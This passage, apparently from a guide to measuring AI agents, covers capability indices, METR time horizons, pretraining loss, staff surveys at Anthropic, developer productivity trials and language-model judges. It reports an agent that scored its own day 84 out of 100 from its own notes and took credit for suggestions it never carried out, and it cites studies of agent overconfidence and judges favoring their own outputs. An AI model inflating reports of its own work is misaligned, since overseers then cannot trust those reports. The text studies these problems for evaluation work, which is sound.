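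Anthropic used the index to look for acceleration. It divided the slope of the recent trend in AECI scores by the slope of the earlier trend, so a ratio of 1 means no change and 2 means models are gaining points twice as fast. For Claude Mythos Preview, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3. Anthropic warned that few benchmarks were hard enough to measure a model at this level, and that the result was sensitive to which benchmarks were included in the index.

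One new model can easily produce a range that wide. Suppose the earlier trend was 15 points a year, and the new model scores 14 points more than a model from six months before. That is a pace of 28 points a year, a ratio of about 1.9. If the new model also scores 10 points more than a model from two months before, starting the recent trend from that model gives 60 points a year, a ratio of 4. If measurement error could put the new model's score off by 4 points either way, the lower ratio could be anything from 1.3 to 2.4, and the higher one from 2.4 to 5.6.

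More models narrow the range. By November 2026 METR had examined Anthropic's progress using internal data, including benchmark scores of unreleased models. It estimated that AECI scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that an earlier system card had put the figure at about 1.7, and that adding recent internal models raised it. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that improves AI.) METR's central estimate of the speedup in overall capabilities, which drew on more than the AECI, was about 2 times, with an interval from roughly 1.3 to 3.

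The figure matters for Anthropic's threshold on AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the pace must double relative to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and that the automation of research must be a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. An interval from 1.3 to 3 can't settle that, since it includes values both below and above 2.

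Outsiders can't check much of the rest. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI had probably driven much of the gain but cited no decisive evidence.

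The published chart is consistent with more than one explanation. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter dprkay (2026) redrew it with different sets of models and suspected a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a milder acceleration. A line with that shape fit the data quite well, with a later slope 1.63 times the earlier one. METR argues against a jump alone in its assessment, but a jump combined with a smaller change in slope is harder to rule out.

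The blogger nostalgebraist, in a post on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024 onward), raised a different doubt, about the cause of the speedup. In Epoch AI's public index, OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's models did not speed up this way in 2024, but did by a similar factor in late 2025. Nostalgebraist's explanation is that Anthropic may have adopted the same training method later. If so, the slope ratio would still be correct but would no longer be a reason for alarm, because coding agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused OpenAI's speedup. This is the best of the less alarming explanations, although public data on single companies is sparse and the evidence METR found most informative is not public.

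The joint scale connects scores from before and after a change of tests, and it allows fair comparisons between models that took different tests. But it can't place a model that scores near the maximum on nearly all the tests. That requires harder items, and a laboratory that adds them only after a strong model arrives will have a vague estimate for the model it worries about.

### Difficulty in hours of human work

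METR's *time horizon* uses nearly the same mathematics as the ECI but gives the scale a familiar unit. As described in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then fits an S-shaped curve for each AI agent that relates this time to the agent's chance of success. The 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which the curve passes through one half. In symbols, for a task that takes a human time t,

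ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − β log₂ t

where p is the agent's chance of success, a reflects its ability and β is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the task gets twice as long. The left side is zero when p is one half, so the horizon is 2^(a/β).

An agent with a four-hour horizon succeeds on half of four-hour tasks. If β is 0.6, it succeeds on 77 percent of one-hour tasks and 23 percent of sixteen-hour tasks, and its success rate reaches 80 percent only when tasks are as short as about 48 minutes. People often misread the horizon as the time an agent spends working, or as a length below which it reliably finishes every task.

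The human times are estimates too. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that, for a suite of 228 software tasks, METR typically had about four engineers try each task and took the geometric mean of the successful times. For the 29 percent of tasks without valid times of this kind, METR used an expert's estimate.

The horizon has no upper limit in principle, but the suite had too few long tasks to measure the newest models precisely. In January, METR (2026) had enlarged it from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a human eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but within weeks even that was too few. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than twelve times the bottom, or about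 three and a half doublings. Later that spring, METR could give only a lower bound of 16 hours for a model near the limit of what the suite could measure. Bounded tests also run out of hard tasks, but a score of 98 percent can pass for a precise measurement, whereas "at least 16 hours" shows that the upper end is unknown.

METR then added longer tasks. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers public models on work relevant to AI research. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, it grows about tenfold in a year.

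METR also added work that a program can't easily mark, and the models did worse on it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So the longer suite restored the measurement only for tasks with checkable results, and it gives little evidence about whether an agent could decide what to research next.

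A horizon from a test suite may not carry over to a company's own projects either. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the 80 percent success horizons that analysts derived from ECI scores with those OpenAI and Google reported for their own internal work. The derived horizons were 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap may come from the conversion, which relies on two successive statistical fits, but even the smaller gap is about five doublings. A one-week horizon therefore doesn't show that an agent can do a week of ordinary office work unsupervised.

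### Pretraining loss

Loss, the number that OpenAI proposed as a basis for limits on development, can be measured without any tasks. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text. Its loss is the average, over all tokens in the text, of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to that average, and *log-perplexity* is another name for the loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

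Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from training it to predict, or equivalently compress, a huge body of text, and that other techniques mainly make use of the result. On that view, compression measures the source of new abilities directly, and tracking it may help people anticipate those abilities before anyone has thought of a test for them. Pachocki published OpenAI's internal figures even though doing so helps competitors.

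In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed those figures, which cover 13 models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured each model's loss on the same text, taken from its own code and held out of training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

In *gw's Shortform*, forum user gw (2026) offered an ordinary explanation that fits the timing. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, then released two years of research results at once. Delayed progress makes the earlier slope too flat and the later one too steep, so their ratio exaggerates the change in the underlying pace. The user didn't claim this was definitely right, but considered it the explanation to beat. It deserves that status because a ratio with a very small slope in the denominator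 changes a lot when that slope changes slightly.

The slope matters in practice because of the proposed limits on training. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities as models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, without knowing what they will be. Models would have taken about eleven months to cross that range at the pace before 2026, but would need about seven weeks at the newer pace.

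Davidmanheim points out that companies' losses can't be compared directly, because loss is an average per token and Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, each with a total loss of 700, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300. Their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.54, though neither model is better. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix this. The companies would also have to agree on a text to test on, since OpenAI's comes from its private code.

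Replying for Anthropic, Kaplan accepted that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, and included Anthropic's own loss curve. But pretraining loss doesn't capture gains from later training. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with roughly equal pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. If those scores are on the ECI's scale, the difference is as large as the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

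According to Lorica's summary of the reply, a limit on loss alone would also give companies held at that limit a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems, and they could use the wait to find better training methods. Pachocki had proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", so the two positions are closer than they seem. An agent builder who improves an agent by changing its tools or instructions doesn't change the underlying model's pretraining loss.

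### Whether a point means the same everywhere

Finishing places in a race form an *ordinal* scale. They give the order of the runners but not the size of the gaps between them. Finishing times form an *interval* scale, on which equal differences mean equal amounts. Slopes, accelerations and statements such as "twice as fast" make sense only on an interval scale.

Epoch AI presents the ECI as one. In theory, a gain of 10 points should be equally impressive from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. Critics object that the equal steps come from the formula rather than from the models. They have a point, and a little algebra shows it. Replace each capability C with h = 2^(C/5) and each difficulty D with d = 2^(D/5). The ECI formula then becomes

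performance = 1 / (1 + (d/h)^(7.2α))

Each model has the same expected score on every benchmark whichever scale is used, so no benchmark result could favor C over h. But because h doubles with every five-point increase in C, steady growth in C is exponential growth in h. The steps from 110 to 130 and from 130 to 150 are equal on C, while on h the later step is 16 times as large.

Epoch AI noted that, when it launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. The ECI's gentle line and the time horizon's steep curve therefore show largely the same trend, and a reader who finds the curve more alarming is reacting to the choice of scale.

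On any one benchmark, each additional ECI point multiplies the odds of success by a constant factor, but that factor differs between benchmarks. Ten points multiply the odds by 2.2 on WeirdML and by 8.2 on ARC-AGI. We can't tell from benchmark scores whether ten points add as much "ability to do research" at an ECI of 140 as at 110.

Equal steps on METR's scale may not be equally hard for AI, even though time looks like a better unit because every hour is the same length. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises by the same amount with every doubling of human time. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by reanalyzing the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks, replacing METR's straight line with a flexible curve that could never go down. The fitted curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person half an hour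 was hardly more difficult for the AI systems than one that takes a few minutes.

Raising an agent's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and look equally large on METR's chart. If an agent's horizon rises from 4 minutes to 15, its builder has probably made a small improvement.

The evidence for the flat stretch is reasonably good. Nguyen and Fithian fitted two new statistical models to part of the data and used them to predict results on task families they had left out. Both models beat the standard method on all 12 measures of accuracy. The advantage came mostly from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, where the flat stretch matters. For most individual systems, the advantage was too small to distinguish from chance, and for the strongest systems all the methods nearly agreed.

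They also found that repeated runs provide less information than they seem to. If all runs were independent, about 60 percent of the sets of repeated attempts by one system at one task should have been all successes or all failures, but 83 percent were. A system tends to be able to do a task or not, so a builder with a fixed budget will usually learn more from adding tasks than from repeating them.

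Nguyen and Fithian's model also gives each system a plain ability score, with no conversion into minutes. Their most surprising result is that these scores, after rescaling, matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's numbers therefore measure software ability well, even in the range where they are misleading as estimates of minutes. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend in the published numbers, but they see no reason why tasks longer than those in the old suite should continue the straight line. Difficulty could flatten again between a day and a month of human work, or rise steeply. Until somebody estimates the curve for the newer and longer tasks, we won't know how much ability a doubling from one week to two represents.

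Several useful conclusions depend only on the order of the scores, so they hold on any scale that preserves that order. If two versions of Packhorse differ by more than the error, the better one stays better. The same is true of the conclusion that a new model is the strongest so far, or that an update has made an agent worse. Changing the scale also leaves dates unchanged, such as the roughly 14 months between the releases of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. If one company took 14 months to get from one model's level to another's and a rival took seven, the rival was faster, however many points separate the two levels.

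Acceleration within a single company is harder to measure, because its best model passes each level only once. If its scores go 100, 110, 130 in successive years, progress has doubled in speed on that scale. Another scale that ranks the three models in the same order could score them 100, 115, 130, which shows no acceleration.

The usual defense is that several measures agree. Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90 percent in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40 percent that October. In a closer analysis, it found acceleration in three of four measures, but not in the second version of WeirdML. The three that agree lean toward coding and mathematics, where reasoning models improved most, so they are only partly independent.

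This weakens the case for using the AECI to judge whether Anthropic's threshold has been met. A slope ratio of 1.9 shows that the pace has nearly doubled only if AECI points are equal steps in the capability Anthropic cares about. Evidence measured in a unit such as time would avoid this assumption. For example, Anthropic could compare how long similar research projects took before its staff had these models with how long they take now.

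## When the project's own staff supply the ratings

Builders tend to turn to colleagues' opinions once their tests saturate, because opinions are easy to collect and don't require anyone to write harder tasks. Such an opinion is a *self-rating*, a judgment of a system made by the people who build it or by the system itself. Psychologists have long studied how well people judge their own abilities, which is a similar question.

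Mabe and West found a moderate link between self-ratings and measured performance in a 1982 review. Zell and Krizan (2014) later pooled many such reviews in *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?*, covering more than 330,000 people (Iowa State University, 2014). The average correlation was 0.29, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and the individual reviews ranged from 0.09 to 0.63. A correlation of 0.29 is weak for practical purposes. If ratings and abilities both follow bell-shaped distributions, a person whose self-rating is above the median has about a 59 percent chance of having above-median ability, compared with 50 percent by chance.

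The link between self-ratings and performance was stronger for specific skills than for broad ones, and for tasks that were objective, familiar or simple. People judged their language skills quite accurately, for example. The Association for Psychological Science's *You're Not Always as Capable as You Think* relates this to feedback, since a listener either understands you or doesn't. By the same logic, the Packhorse team should be better at judging whether its agent can repair a certain kind of date bug than at judging "how much useful work it can do unaided".

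A correlation also can't reveal systematic error, because it stays the same if all five team members rate Packhorse two points too high every week. Several biases push everyone's ratings in the same direction. Raters are often lenient, especially toward their own work. They also let one striking success influence how they rate everything else, which psychologists call the *halo effect*, so a brilliant repair on Thursday can raise Friday's rating for caution. The wording of a question can suggest an answer, and people who can guess what the questioner hopes to hear tend to shift their answers toward it.

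### Sixteen colleagues and one threshold

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) assesses whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. Most of the company's autonomy tests had saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher ("L4" in Anthropic's job grades) within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffolding and tools.

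METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) made the details of the survey public. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1 percent had to choose the same answer as one who put it at 45 percent. If all 16 had privately thought 40 percent, the survey would have produced a unanimous "unlikely", and Anthropic would have used that to support a claim of very low risk. METR rated this a significant issue.

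METR also thought the survey's framing might have lowered the answers, though it considered this minor. The title was "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", where ASL-4 is a level in Anthropic's safety policy. Employees read in the opening that their answers were a main input on "ruling out or in" that level, which at least mentions both outcomes. The heading above the key question was more leading, because it referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

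Five of the 16 nevertheless gave a higher answer than "unlikely". Anthropic messaged those five directly and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR worried that people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey, though it saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it read.

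Following up with only one side distorts the result even if nobody feels any pressure. Suppose eight of 16 people think the model qualifies and eight think it doesn't, but two people in each group misread the question and tick the wrong box. The first count is still eight to eight because the mistakes cancel. If the company then talks only to those who ticked "qualifies", it corrects the two mistakes there but misses the two among the people who ticked the other box. The count becomes six to ten, which is wrong even though both corrections were right.

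Anthropic wrote in its published summary that "none of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined," but one of the five never answered the question directly. In its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. Anthropic could accurately have written that, after follow-up, 15 people put the chance below 50 percent and one did not answer. METR dropped the objection from an updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

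METR treated the small sample as another minor issue, and some arithmetic supports that ranking. If the errors of any two raters have a correlation of ρ, then n raters are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Colleagues who use the same model, read the same internal messages and answer the same leading question will share much of their error. With ρ at 0.5, 16 raters are worth 1.9 independent ones and 130 raters are worth 1.98. No number of raters would be worth more than two. A larger survey is still better, but Anthropic would have gained more from changing the answer options.

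METR also doubted that the employees could say how good a model might become with better scaffolding when they had spent little time with it. It added that a model could dramatically speed up AI research without replacing researchers, for instance by running all the experiments while people chose the direction. In that case, the employees could have answered the survey question correctly and Anthropic would still have missed the danger.

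Even so, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied largely on evidence from outside the report. METR had tested the model itself, and after months of public use there were no credible accounts of Opus 4.6 automating a risky field of science. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had only had the original report to go on. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but let METR publish it without redactions.

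### A fourfold gain in productivity

In April, Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Claude Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50 percent chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic did not follow up with them this time, but suspected that clarifying conversations would have lowered the numbers, as they had for the previous model.

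Before any follow-up, five of 16 people surveyed about Opus 4.6 answered above "unlikely". At most five of 18 gave Mythos Preview even odds or better, though Anthropic described it as a much larger jump than most releases. The samples are small and the questions may have been worded differently, so these results can't show that opinion stayed the same. But a measure that hardly changes between those two models is of little use for tracking progress.

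Anthropic also asked technical staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them, compared with having no AI. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4x. Anthropic took this seriously but estimated that overall AI progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2, because research also needs computing power to test promising ideas at scale. It wrote that doubling the pace through productivity alone would take a gain roughly ten times as large.

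Under a power law, multiplying researchers' productivity by L speeds up progress by a factor of L^ε. If doubling the rate of progress requires L = 40, then ε = ln 2 / ln 40, or about 0.19, and a fourfold productivity gain speeds up progress by a factor of only 4^0.19, or about 1.3.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is skeptical of that conversion. Redwood, an AI safety research group, assumes that two thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms and one third from larger training runs, and that only the first part benefits from faster researchers:

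overall speedup = ⅔ × L^0.55 + ⅓

Under this formula, a fourfold productivity gain speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.75, and doubling the pace takes only a 5.3-fold gain. The exponent, which reflects how much algorithm research depends on labor rather than computing power, is a guess. Redwood finds values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. At 0.3, doubling the pace would take a 21-fold gain. At 0.7, it would take only a 3.7-fold gain, so a fourfold gain would already have been enough. Even a perfect measurement of productivity would therefore not establish how close Anthropic was to its threshold.

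The measurement was far from perfect, and Anthropic did not publish the question. Redwood lists several things "productivity" could mean. One is that the company would do equally well if its staff had no AI but did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Another is that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. The second is a much weaker claim, because people with AI do many jobs they would never have bothered to do without it. Redwood guessed, with low confidence, that the first kind of gain was about 1.55 times, which in its formula speeds up progress by less than 20 percent.

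A survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026) supports the distinction. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed, but three differently worded questions about the value of their work produced medians between 1.4 and 2. METR illustrates the difference with a researcher who quickly builds an interactive dashboard that would once have taken far longer but matters little to the project. Wording also affected the results, as answers differed noticeably between two value questions that METR had designed to produce equivalent answers.

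The survey was a convenience sample, and only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed took part. METR looked closely at seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public work from two of them, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees reported lower gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew of the organization's earlier research on overestimation. Their estimates may have been more accurate, or they may have overcorrected.

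Anthropic had its own evidence that first impressions tend to be too favorable. In the first weeks of internal use, staff credited Mythos Preview with several major research contributions. Anthropic checked each one and found a real contribution that was smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind. In some apparent discoveries, the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledged that it had mainly checked positive claims, which has the same flaw as questioning only the five high answers. This check would not have found a large contribution by the model that everyone had overlooked.

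### What Anthropic measured in August

Anthropic had added a test called CoBench by the time of its August 2026 Risk Report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes it as a set of past problems inside Anthropic that people have since solved, scored by the share whose root cause a model can find. Mythos Preview scored 54.8 percent, the later Mythos 5 scored 50.3, and Model 2 scored 62.8. Model 2 is a stronger internal model that Anthropic did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic thinks a model that could fully substitute for its research staff would score about 85.

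This is better evidence than an opinion survey because the problems come from real work and have known answers. The scores are also far from the ceiling. But the 85 percent mark is still somebody's judgment, and finding the cause of a known problem is only part of a researcher's job. Anthropic also removed the tasks that Mythos Preview solved reliably. Removing them lowers Mythos Preview's score in particular, so its lead over Mythos 5 is probably understated, and Model 2's lead over Mythos Preview may be partly due to the removal.

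The report still included staff opinion. Mowshowitz notes that many engineers now thought Anthropic could replace junior employees within several months, and that an estimate of a 10 percent speedup in robotics research came from a single interviewee. Anthropic also kept tracking its capability index and the pace of progress. In its September system card, Anthropic said that in August it had judged the risk from automated research to be low, but with less confidence than before, because its most concrete tests had saturated and it saw early signs of possible acceleration.

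### Timing developers with and without AI

METR's doubts about such surveys came from an experiment that compared people's impressions with measured times. Between February and June 2025, it studied 16 experienced developers working on their own open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. The developers listed the tasks they meant to do, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. Otherwise, developers might have used AI mainly on easy tasks, which would have made working with AI look faster than it is.

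The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed AI had reduced it by 20 percent. Tasks actually took 19 percent longer with AI, with a 95 percent interval of 2 to 39 percent.

The result describes a particular group of developers using tools that are now long out of date. One participant, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, found it plausible for selected tasks and for developers who mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7, but thought the study less clean than many readers assumed. The error in perception still matters for surveys, because these experts were judging work they had just finished and on average got the direction of the effect wrong.

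METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI now cut the original group's time by 18 percent, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more, and the new group's by 4 percent, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include zero, and METR considered the data unreliable. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, warned that people were already quoting the 18 percent as a finding.

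The experiment broke down because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, struggled to say how long a task had taken.

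If developers withhold the tasks where AI helps most, an experiment will underestimate how much time AI saves. Suppose AI saves 10 percent of the time on six of ten equally long tasks and 60 percent on the other four. The overall saving is 30 percent, but if developers keep those four tasks out of the experiment, the measured saving will be only 10 percent.

METR therefore thought its raw figures were probably a lower bound, and that AI was likely speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, though its data were only weak evidence of how much more. It has considered running shorter experiments with higher pay, giving everyone the same tasks, and assigning each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. The last option would stop developers from choosing which tasks to submit, but it would make it even harder to find people willing to give up AI altogether.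 METR also planned to use better questionnaires, although its first experiment had shown that self-reports were unreliable.

It is reasonable for a company to use both controlled experiments and surveys. Experiments now tend to miss the people who gain most, and surveys tend to exaggerate the gains, so the errors at least point in opposite directions.

### Rewriting a survey question

The Packhorse team might write a question with most of the faults METR found:

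> Packhorse safety sign-off. We don't expect Packhorse to be able to work unsupervised soon. Could it replace a junior developer within three months? Likely / Unlikely (less than 50%)

A better version would be:

> This is the December survey on Packhorse. Suppose we spend three months improving Packhorse's tools and instructions, then on March 1 give it 20 jobs chosen at random from the junior developers' February list. What is the probability, from 0 to 100 percent, that it completes at least 16 without help, to the standard we expect from a junior developer? An easy job would be repairing a date format when a failing test already shows the fault. A hard one would be working for a week from a customer's vague complaint that "the totals look wrong". How many hours have you used Packhorse this month? If you can't judge the probability, you can write "can't judge".

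The title and the first sentence no longer reveal which answer would be convenient. Respondents can give any probability, so the results distinguish 1 percent from 45 percent. METR suggested either this or an extra option for chances below 1 percent. The two examples give everyone a similar idea of what the jobs involve. The phrase "at least 16 of 20" takes the place of "replace", which one colleague might take to mean fixing bugs and another to mean attending meetings. The question about hours follows METR's advice to report how much access respondents had to the model. METR would also ask managers or productivity researchers such questions, because they may judge the gains less personally.

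The team should then follow up with everyone who gave a rating. If that takes too long, it can choose people at random from both the high and the low raters. The interviewer shouldn't know the person's rating and should ask everyone the same question, such as what they took "without help" to mean. The team should publish the original ratings next to the revised ones and list anyone who didn't answer as missing.

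On March 1 the team can check the forecasts. A common method is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. If Packhorse fails, a colleague who said 40 percent scores 0.16 and one who said 5 percent scores 0.0025. If it succeeds, they score 0.36 and 0.90. One result proves little about either of them, but if the team forecasts a question like this every month, it will soon see whether its forecasts are consistently too high or too low. If they average 60 percent over two years and Packhorse reaches the mark a quarter of the time, the team knows roughly how much to correct for its own optimism.

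## When a language model grades the agent's work

In February 2026, a developer published a log about an AI agent that graded its own work every night. The agent gave its first day 84 out of 100. The developer then read the full chat history and gave the same day 47 out of 95, or about 49 percent.

The agent had graded the day from its own notes, which the developer compared to a highlight reel. It rated ten qualities from 1 to 10 with no definition of a 5 or a 7, and gave mostly scores of 7 to 9. Some qualities, such as creativity, were too vague to check. The two grades differed most on self-awareness and on proactivity, where the agent took credit for things it had suggested but never done. They were closest on accuracy and reliability, which leave clearer evidence.

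The developer rebuilt the system as two nightly jobs. One extracts events such as failed tasks and corrections from the chat history, and the other computes a score from that list without access to the chat. Six defined qualities replaced the ten, and the owner adds a rating from 1 to 10 each week. On the first night, the scoring job ran before the extraction job existed and produced a score from no data. The next day's score was 68.8 out of 95, which the developer thought was probably still generous. The log has no human score for that day, so we can't tell whether the gap had narrowed. The new system no longer depends on the agent's notes, but the second job can't count a failure that the first one misses. The owner's weekly rating also has no definitions.

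This is one person's account of one day, and the 47 is also an opinion from a developer who had already seen the 84 and may have overcorrected. But Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found similar overconfidence in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, where they asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22 percent of the time predicted 77 percent. The estimates were best calibrated when the prompt told the agent to look for bugs.

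### What the judge sees and returns

Most builders use a separate call to a language model as the judge. Its prompt contains the task, the agent's output and a *rubric*, the written criteria for marking. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) compares three formats: the judge picks the better of two outputs, rates one output on a numeric scale, or answers yes or no to individual criteria.

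With yes-or-no criteria, the judge for Packhorse's safety prompts might be given a request to delete a customer's backups, Packhorse's reply, and the criterion "asks for confirmation before deleting anything". It returns true or false. A program then collects the verdicts, applies any weights and averages the results. The program also needs a rule for verdicts it can't read, because counting them as passes will inflate the score. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) found that about 9.7 percent of its judges' verdicts were missing or unusable.

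A judge can miss a failure because the evidence isn't in its prompt. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 931 recorded runs of agents that operate phones. Showing a judge 48 screenshots instead of only the last one raised its accuracy by 2.4 to 7 percentage points.

The verdict also has to reach whoever decides on a release. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand. In a batch of 100 conversations, the automatic check that could block a release flagged none, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. Across 220 conversations, the judge wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, 114 of them about order confirmations or the contents of the cart. But its rubric covered only intent, brand voice and personalization, so it filed 113 of those 114 notes under brand voice.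 The release check used only crashes and a few fixed rules, not the rubric scores, so a better judge would not have fixed the problem.

### Favoritism, order and length

A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. To separate bias from quality, Pombal and colleagues used criteria that a program can check, such as unit tests for code. When an output failed a criterion, they measured how often each of 12 judges passed it anyway. On a coding benchmark, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to make this mistake for its own code as for code from unrelated models. That ratio exaggerates the practical effect, because 97 percent of GPT-5's verdicts were correct overall. Some mistakes in its code were also harder to spot, and among answers of similar difficulty the ratio was between 7 and 15. On a test of following instructions, 11 of the 12 judges favored their own answers, but the effect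 was statistically significant for only two.

On HealthBench, where many criteria are subjective, GPT-5 scored its own answers more than 4 points higher, out of 100, than a panel of judges did. The panel's majority vote is only a proxy for the correct grade, but 4 points is more than the gap between many rival models.

Favoritism can extend to related models. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of older open models judge one another in 9,312 comparisons. To cancel out the quality of the answers, they measured how much more support a family's answers got from a judge of the same family than from the other judges. All four families gained, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Text from a judge's own family was also more predictable to that judge, which accounted statistically for much of the effect.

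Other studies found little or no favoritism in some judges. In the phone experiments, Wang and colleagues found that a Qwen judge was harsher on failed runs by its own family. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were biased toward their own answers, two weaker Claude models showed almost no bias, and Llama 3 8B was biased against its own. Because the bias varies, a builder can't correct for it by subtracting a standard amount, and the practical precaution is to use a judge from a different family than the agent's model. If Packhorse and its judge share a model, a constant bias toward that model may not distort the weekly trend, but it will make a switch to a better model from another company look like a smaller gain, or even a loss.

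Judges that compare two answers are also sensitive to the order of the answers. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, swapping the answers changed the winner in 55.4 percent of pairs. Random choices would change it only half the time, so position often outweighed content. Stronger judges do better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports a reversal rate of 32 percent for a small Qwen3 judge and 14.7 percent for MiniMax-M2.7. Padding an answer with harmless filler misled the small judge 55 percent of the time and the MiniMax judges about 13 percent. The usual remedy for order effects is to run every comparison both ways and count contradictory verdicts as a tie.

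Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority vote helps little. Yang and colleagues found that the errors in repeated votes were correlated at 0.66 to 0.97. By the formula for correlated raters, five votes with a correlation of 0.7 are equivalent to only 1.3 independent votes. Using five votes raised the small judge's accuracy only from 46.3 to 48.2 percent.

### Leniency and agreement with people

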